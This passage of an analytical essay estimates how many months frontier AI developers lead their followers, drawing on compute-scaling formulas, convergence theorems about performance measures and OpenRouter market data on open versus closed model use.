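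The forecast also depends on whose compute growth slows. If only the leader's training compute stopped growing, and the follower's kept growing fivefold a year, the tenfold ratio would disappear in about 17 months. The popular argument that a wall in scaling would let followers catch up therefore holds if only the leader has reached that wall.

The formula can hold even when AI speeds up AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that a laboratory's progress depends on its research compute and on how good its own best model is, so each gain speeds up the next. It also assumes that compute doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, a laboratory that starts six months late and gives half as large a share of its compute to research still reaches every milestone exactly six months after the leader. As research speeds up, the same six-month lag amounts to a larger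 gap in capability.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long rivals would keep to a pause in AI development, has a matching result. A follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader needs half the leader's compute to avoid falling further behind. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could stay six months behind only by learning some of the leader's methods.

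### The Meek Models argument

So far the follower's budget has grown as fast as the leader's. Gundlach and colleagues' *Meek Models* takes the opposite case, a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every training run while the leader's spending grows 3.57 times a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves 1.4 times a year, and from better methods, which improve 2.8 times. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92 times a year and the leader's 14 times. After t years, their losses differ by:

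ΔL = A·(3.92^t·C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−α)

C0 is the compute both start with, about 10^20 FLOP, and A and α come from the Chinchilla fit. The floor L0 cancels out because it is the same for both.

The difference starts at zero. At first the leader's loss falls much faster, so the gap widens. But each further reduction is a share of a shrinking remainder, and after a few years the leader has little reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty. The gap peaks when the two losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative to zero gives the date:

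t = ln( ln 14 / ln 3.92 ) / (α · ln 3.57)

With α = 0.155, that is 3.3 years. The table follows both developers further:

| Year | Meek developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 9.6 years |

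The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from the same growth rates. By year 20 the gap in loss has almost disappeared, but the meek developer has only just reached the level the leader passed in year 10. So *Meek Models* in effect argues that being years behind eventually stops mattering, and this holds only where small differences in loss don't matter.

To judge how small a difference in loss is, Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of ordinary text an ideal judge would need to decide, with 95% reliability, which model predicts the text better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the difference is at its peak and about 220 in year 20. They read the increase as evidence that the models become hard to tell apart. But 220 tokens is a long paragraph, so a customer who used both models all day would give an ideal judge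 more than enough text.

The date of the peak depends on the inputs. With an exponent of 0.057, close to Kaplan's, the peak comes after nine or ten years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and spending grows 3.5-fold, it comes after 2.4 years. Both times are counted from when the fixed budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model, which for $1,000 was 2017.

The evidence for the predicted pattern is mixed. The theory predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters, which were near the state of the art around 2023, will be widest in about 2027. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the gap has so far been widest in 2023 and 2024. Gundlach and colleagues call these data inconclusive and say the gap by model size looks constant or growing. When they instead compared models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best available at any price, the scores converged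 quickly.

They explain why models converge faster when compared by price. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, a customer can afford one ten times as large, which under the Chinchilla rule is trained with a hundred times the compute. They estimate that the effective model size a fixed budget can run grows at least ninefold a year, so the customer can soon afford the best model on offer and the gap falls to zero. The explanation covers a single answer without long reasoning, and it assumes that someone has already trained the larger model and offers it at cost.

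Moonshot and Z.ai aren't meek developers in this sense, since their budgets grow. If a follower's compute stays a constant fraction of the leader's, the gap in loss shrinks from the start. *Meek Models* describes a university department or a small company better than it describes the makers of the best open-weight models.

### When does the gap close?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) pointed out that falling costs help both the leaders and those behind them. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That drop let many more people build one (the access effect) and let the biggest spenders build a better one for the same money (the performance effect). Leaders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, unless performance has a ceiling. For example,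 nobody leads any more in reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turned the ceiling into a theorem. The team, which includes all three authors of *Meek Models*, compares two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. P(C) is any measure of performance that changes smoothly with compute C and never falls as C rises. Then:

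- If P has an upper limit, the gap between the developers goes to zero. Both approach the same limit, and the leader only gets there sooner.
- If P has no upper limit, the gap goes to zero only if P grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C goes to zero. This part needs one more condition, that the slope of P against log log C eventually moves in only one direction.

The double logarithm arises because compute grows exponentially. After t years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are roughly t·ln b and t·ln a, where b and a are their yearly growth factors, so the ratio of the logarithms settles at ln b/ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. With the growth factors in *Meek Models*, 14 and 3.92, the difference settles at 0.66. On a measure that grows like log log C, the gap between the developers therefore settles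 at a fixed size. On a slower-growing measure the gap closes, and on a faster-growing one, such as log C, it widens forever.

Hardly anything useful grows as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP. In practice, then, convergence depends on whether the measure has a ceiling. The result also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

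When a follower's compute stays a constant fraction of the leader's, the gap between them stays constant on a measure that improves linearly with log C, shrinks on one that improves more slowly, and grows on one that improves faster. In the table above, the index gap therefore stayed at 9.5 points, while the loss gap shrank and the task-length gap grew.

### Two engineers, one model

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agents' work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agents can finish at an acceptable error rate.

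A simple calculation can put their needs into numbers. It assumes that a task consists of independent steps and fails if any step fails. Suppose the leader's model gets 1% of steps wrong. If errors fall with compute as fast as reducible loss does, a follower's model with a tenth of the compute gets 1.43% wrong.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, today | 90.4% | 86.6% | 3.8 points |
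| Success on a 10-step task, once errors are ten times rarer | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 points |
| Steps finished half the time, today | 69 | 48 | 21 |
| Steps finished half the time, once errors are ten times rarer | 693 | 485 | 208 |

If effective compute grew 30-fold a year, errors would take about four and a half years to fall tenfold. By then, an engineer who checks the work would barely notice which model she was using, but the choice of model would matter ten times as much as before to an engineer who hands over long tasks.

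Fogelson and colleagues also plotted a stylised version using METR's time horizon, which they don't intend as a forecast. Both developers start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and the meek one then follows the same path at 0.55 times the other's speed. By their formulas, the gap in success on one-hour tasks is widest in autumn 2026, at about 34 percentage points, and falls below 3 points by early 2033. Over the same years, the gap between the developers' time horizons grows from about 5 hours to 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work.

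Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, since agents notice many of their mistakes and go back to fix them. A harder problem is that the engineer may not keep checking every few hours. If the agent is right 99% of the time, she has good reason to check once a day instead, and then once a week. Each change puts her back on the steep part of a new curve, where the leader's advantage is large. A ceiling therefore protects the follower only if the tasks stay the same length.

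In some work, more skill adds little beyond a certain threshold. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so nobody needs a stronger program for that purpose, even though chess programs keep improving against each other. Some dangerous abilities have a similar threshold. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, an open model, broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A better closed model might have done it for less, but the open model was already capable of it.

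The theorem doesn't apply to a prize that goes only to the best model, such as a contract for the top score, because the prize depends on rank. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and lawsuits as examples. The leader can keep winning these even after its margin has become tiny.

### The same test for inference budgets

Fogelson and colleagues apply the argument to two users of equally well-trained models, one of whom can afford a faster-growing number of tokens. With repeated attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of at least one success in k attempts often follows this curve:

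ln(success rate) = a·k^b

Both a and b are negative, so the success rate approaches 100% and the gap must close. With invented values of a = −3 and b = −0.4, ten attempts succeed 30% of the time and a hundred succeed 62% of the time, a gap of 32 points. Between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, the gap is only 4 points. As with training, errors can keep falling by orders of magnitude without limit, so someone who needs extreme reliability would still benefit from the larger budget.

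For long tasks, the paper relies on earlier evidence that each increase in inference compute lengthens METR's time horizon by much less than the last. In AISI's later hacking tests, however, the length of task that models could complete kept rising steeply with the budget. If that trend continued, the gap between rich and poor users would never close, but nobody knows how far it will continue.

The paper leaves two cases open. In the first, the leader's training and inference budgets both grow faster than the follower's, as is true of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the second, a company uses its extra inference to do more tasks instead of doing each one better. Parrack's argument that the nine-to-one ratio matters depends largely on this second case. More compute lets a company run more AI workers and experiments in parallel, and a lead in months doesn't measure how many it can run.

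### Relaxing the assumptions

The eight-month forecast assumes that both companies use the same methods and grow at the same rate. A one-off advantage for either side can go into the formula as a change in R:

| Assumption | Effective ratio | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods, equal growth | 10 | 8.1 months |
| Private methods make the leader's compute go three times as far | 30 | 12.0 months |
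| Distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far | 3.3 | 4.2 months |
| Both of these | 10 | 8.1 months |
| The follower's compute grows 2.5 times a year instead of 5, after two years | 40 | 13.0 months |

**Private methods** lengthen the lead. The factor of three is only an illustration, because the evidence on how large the factor is is hard to apply to today's leaders. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to divide differences in MMLU-Pro scores between training compute, progress shared by everyone, the developer and the individual model. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, but mostly with small models. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

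That seems to contradict Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Part of the explanation is that the data end before GPT-5 and Grok 4. The best model in the final period was GPT-4.5, a very large run that used its compute unusually inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. Also, some of the "secret sauce" behind the 61-fold figure may be distillation from larger models, because Mertens and colleagues count good teacher models as part of a developer's efficiency.

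Fogelson and colleagues note that their theorem survives private methods as long as some progress still reaches everyone, though convergence could take far longer.

**Scale-dependent improvements** also lengthen the lead, but only slightly if both sides know the method. In Davidson's invented example, the method reduces the compute needed 2.5-fold for the leader and 1.4-fold for the follower, which would raise the effective ratio to 18 and the lead to ten months at most. In the theorem, such improvements act like faster growth in the leader's spending, so they delay convergence on measures with a ceiling but don't prevent it.

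Distillation shortens the lead, and it may be the main reason why the observed lag is shorter than eight months. Its effect depends on the leader continuing to advance. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America, including distillation, smuggled chips and purchased practice tasks. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would get less from America too. A forecast that treats the follower's speed as fixed would then predict too early a date for it to catch up.

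**Unequal inference budgets** can widen or narrow the lead, because extra tokens help the follower most on tasks that both models can do and the leader most on long, difficult ones. A single forecast in months therefore hides how much the lead varies by task. There is almost no lead on short problems that software can check, and the lead is well above the average on work that takes weeks.

**Chip limits** lengthen the lead gradually. If the follower's compute grew 2.5 times a year while the leader's grew 5 times, the ratio between them would double every year and the lag would increase by 2.4 months a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. By the formula, losing distillation entirely would produce a lag of about eight months with no change in chips,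 and two years of this slower compute growth would produce a lag of nine months even if distillation continued to triple the value of the follower's compute.

Given these adjustments and the uncertainty about efficiency, a lead of three to thirteen months is a defensible forecast for the next two years. A forecast of convergence within months, or of a lead of several years, would be justified only if growth changed a lot on one side and not the other.

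### What is a lead worth?

An eight-month lead gives the leader roughly eight months in which only its customers can do something new. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) describes this by assuming that each buyer pays for a model only if its quality meets the threshold for the buyer's job. The leader can charge a premium to buyers whose thresholds fall between the quality of the follower's model and that of its own. Buyers with lower thresholds can use the follower's cheaper model, and neither model is good enough for buyers with higher ones.

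The premium therefore depends on both how wide the gap is and how many valuable jobs lie within it. A slowdown would give the leader a longer monopoly on each new ability but fewer new abilities to sell.

Recent evidence suggests that the typical developer now pays less attention to a model's lead. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that a 10-point advantage brings a model 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. If every point raises traffic by the same percentage, each added about 5.4% then and adds about 1.8% now. That month, Claude Opus 5.5 was 3 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. At the newer rate, that lead would bring about 6% more traffic, compared with 17% at the older one.

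Usage has shifted in the same direction. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens processed through its service, which gives developers access to models from many companies. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the last full week of November 2026. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that about 80% of the volume in six weeks of OpenRouter's data went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to those costing $5 or more. Selland asks whether the leaders now supply more ability than most customers can use, which the business scholar Clayton Christensen called overshooting.

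Token counts make the leaders' position look worse than it is. Agents send most of the tokens, and they reread their earlier work at every step, so in October 99% of the tokens in agents' requests were input. A customer can move this bulk work to a cheap model, which changes the token shares enormously, and still use the expensive model for the difficult part.

According to OpenRouter, closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the spending, though they handle only 22% of the tokens. Customers therefore pay roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Closed models also handled about 15 times as many tokens as a year earlier, despite their much smaller share, because total weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens.

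Only part of the price difference is a reward for being ahead. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Customers who paid ten times as much for an equal score must have been paying for something else, such as reliability, better software around the model, or abilities that the score didn't capture. This finding dates from December 2025, when a 10-point advantage still brought much more traffic.

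Lower prices alone can't explain the growth in use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% fall in price raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November 2026. At that rate, the fall would have raised use about sevenfold, but paid use rose 52-fold. Most of the increase came from new kinds of work, especially by agents, and a lead is most valuable in new work. But since early October, spending has grown more slowly than use.

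OpenRouter's figures exclude large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and its customers are probably more willing to switch than most, because the service is designed for switching. The fall from 69% to 20% is therefore good evidence about developers who compare models, but weaker evidence about the customers who bring in most of the leaders' revenue.

The value of a lead also affects the formula, because the leader uses revenue from its lead to pay for compute. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if revenue stops growing fast enough to justify larger runs, the difference in compute between leaders and followers may shrink. If falling premiums halved the compute ratio R from ten to five over a few years, a lead of 8.1 months would shrink to 5.7 months, even if no follower improved its methods.
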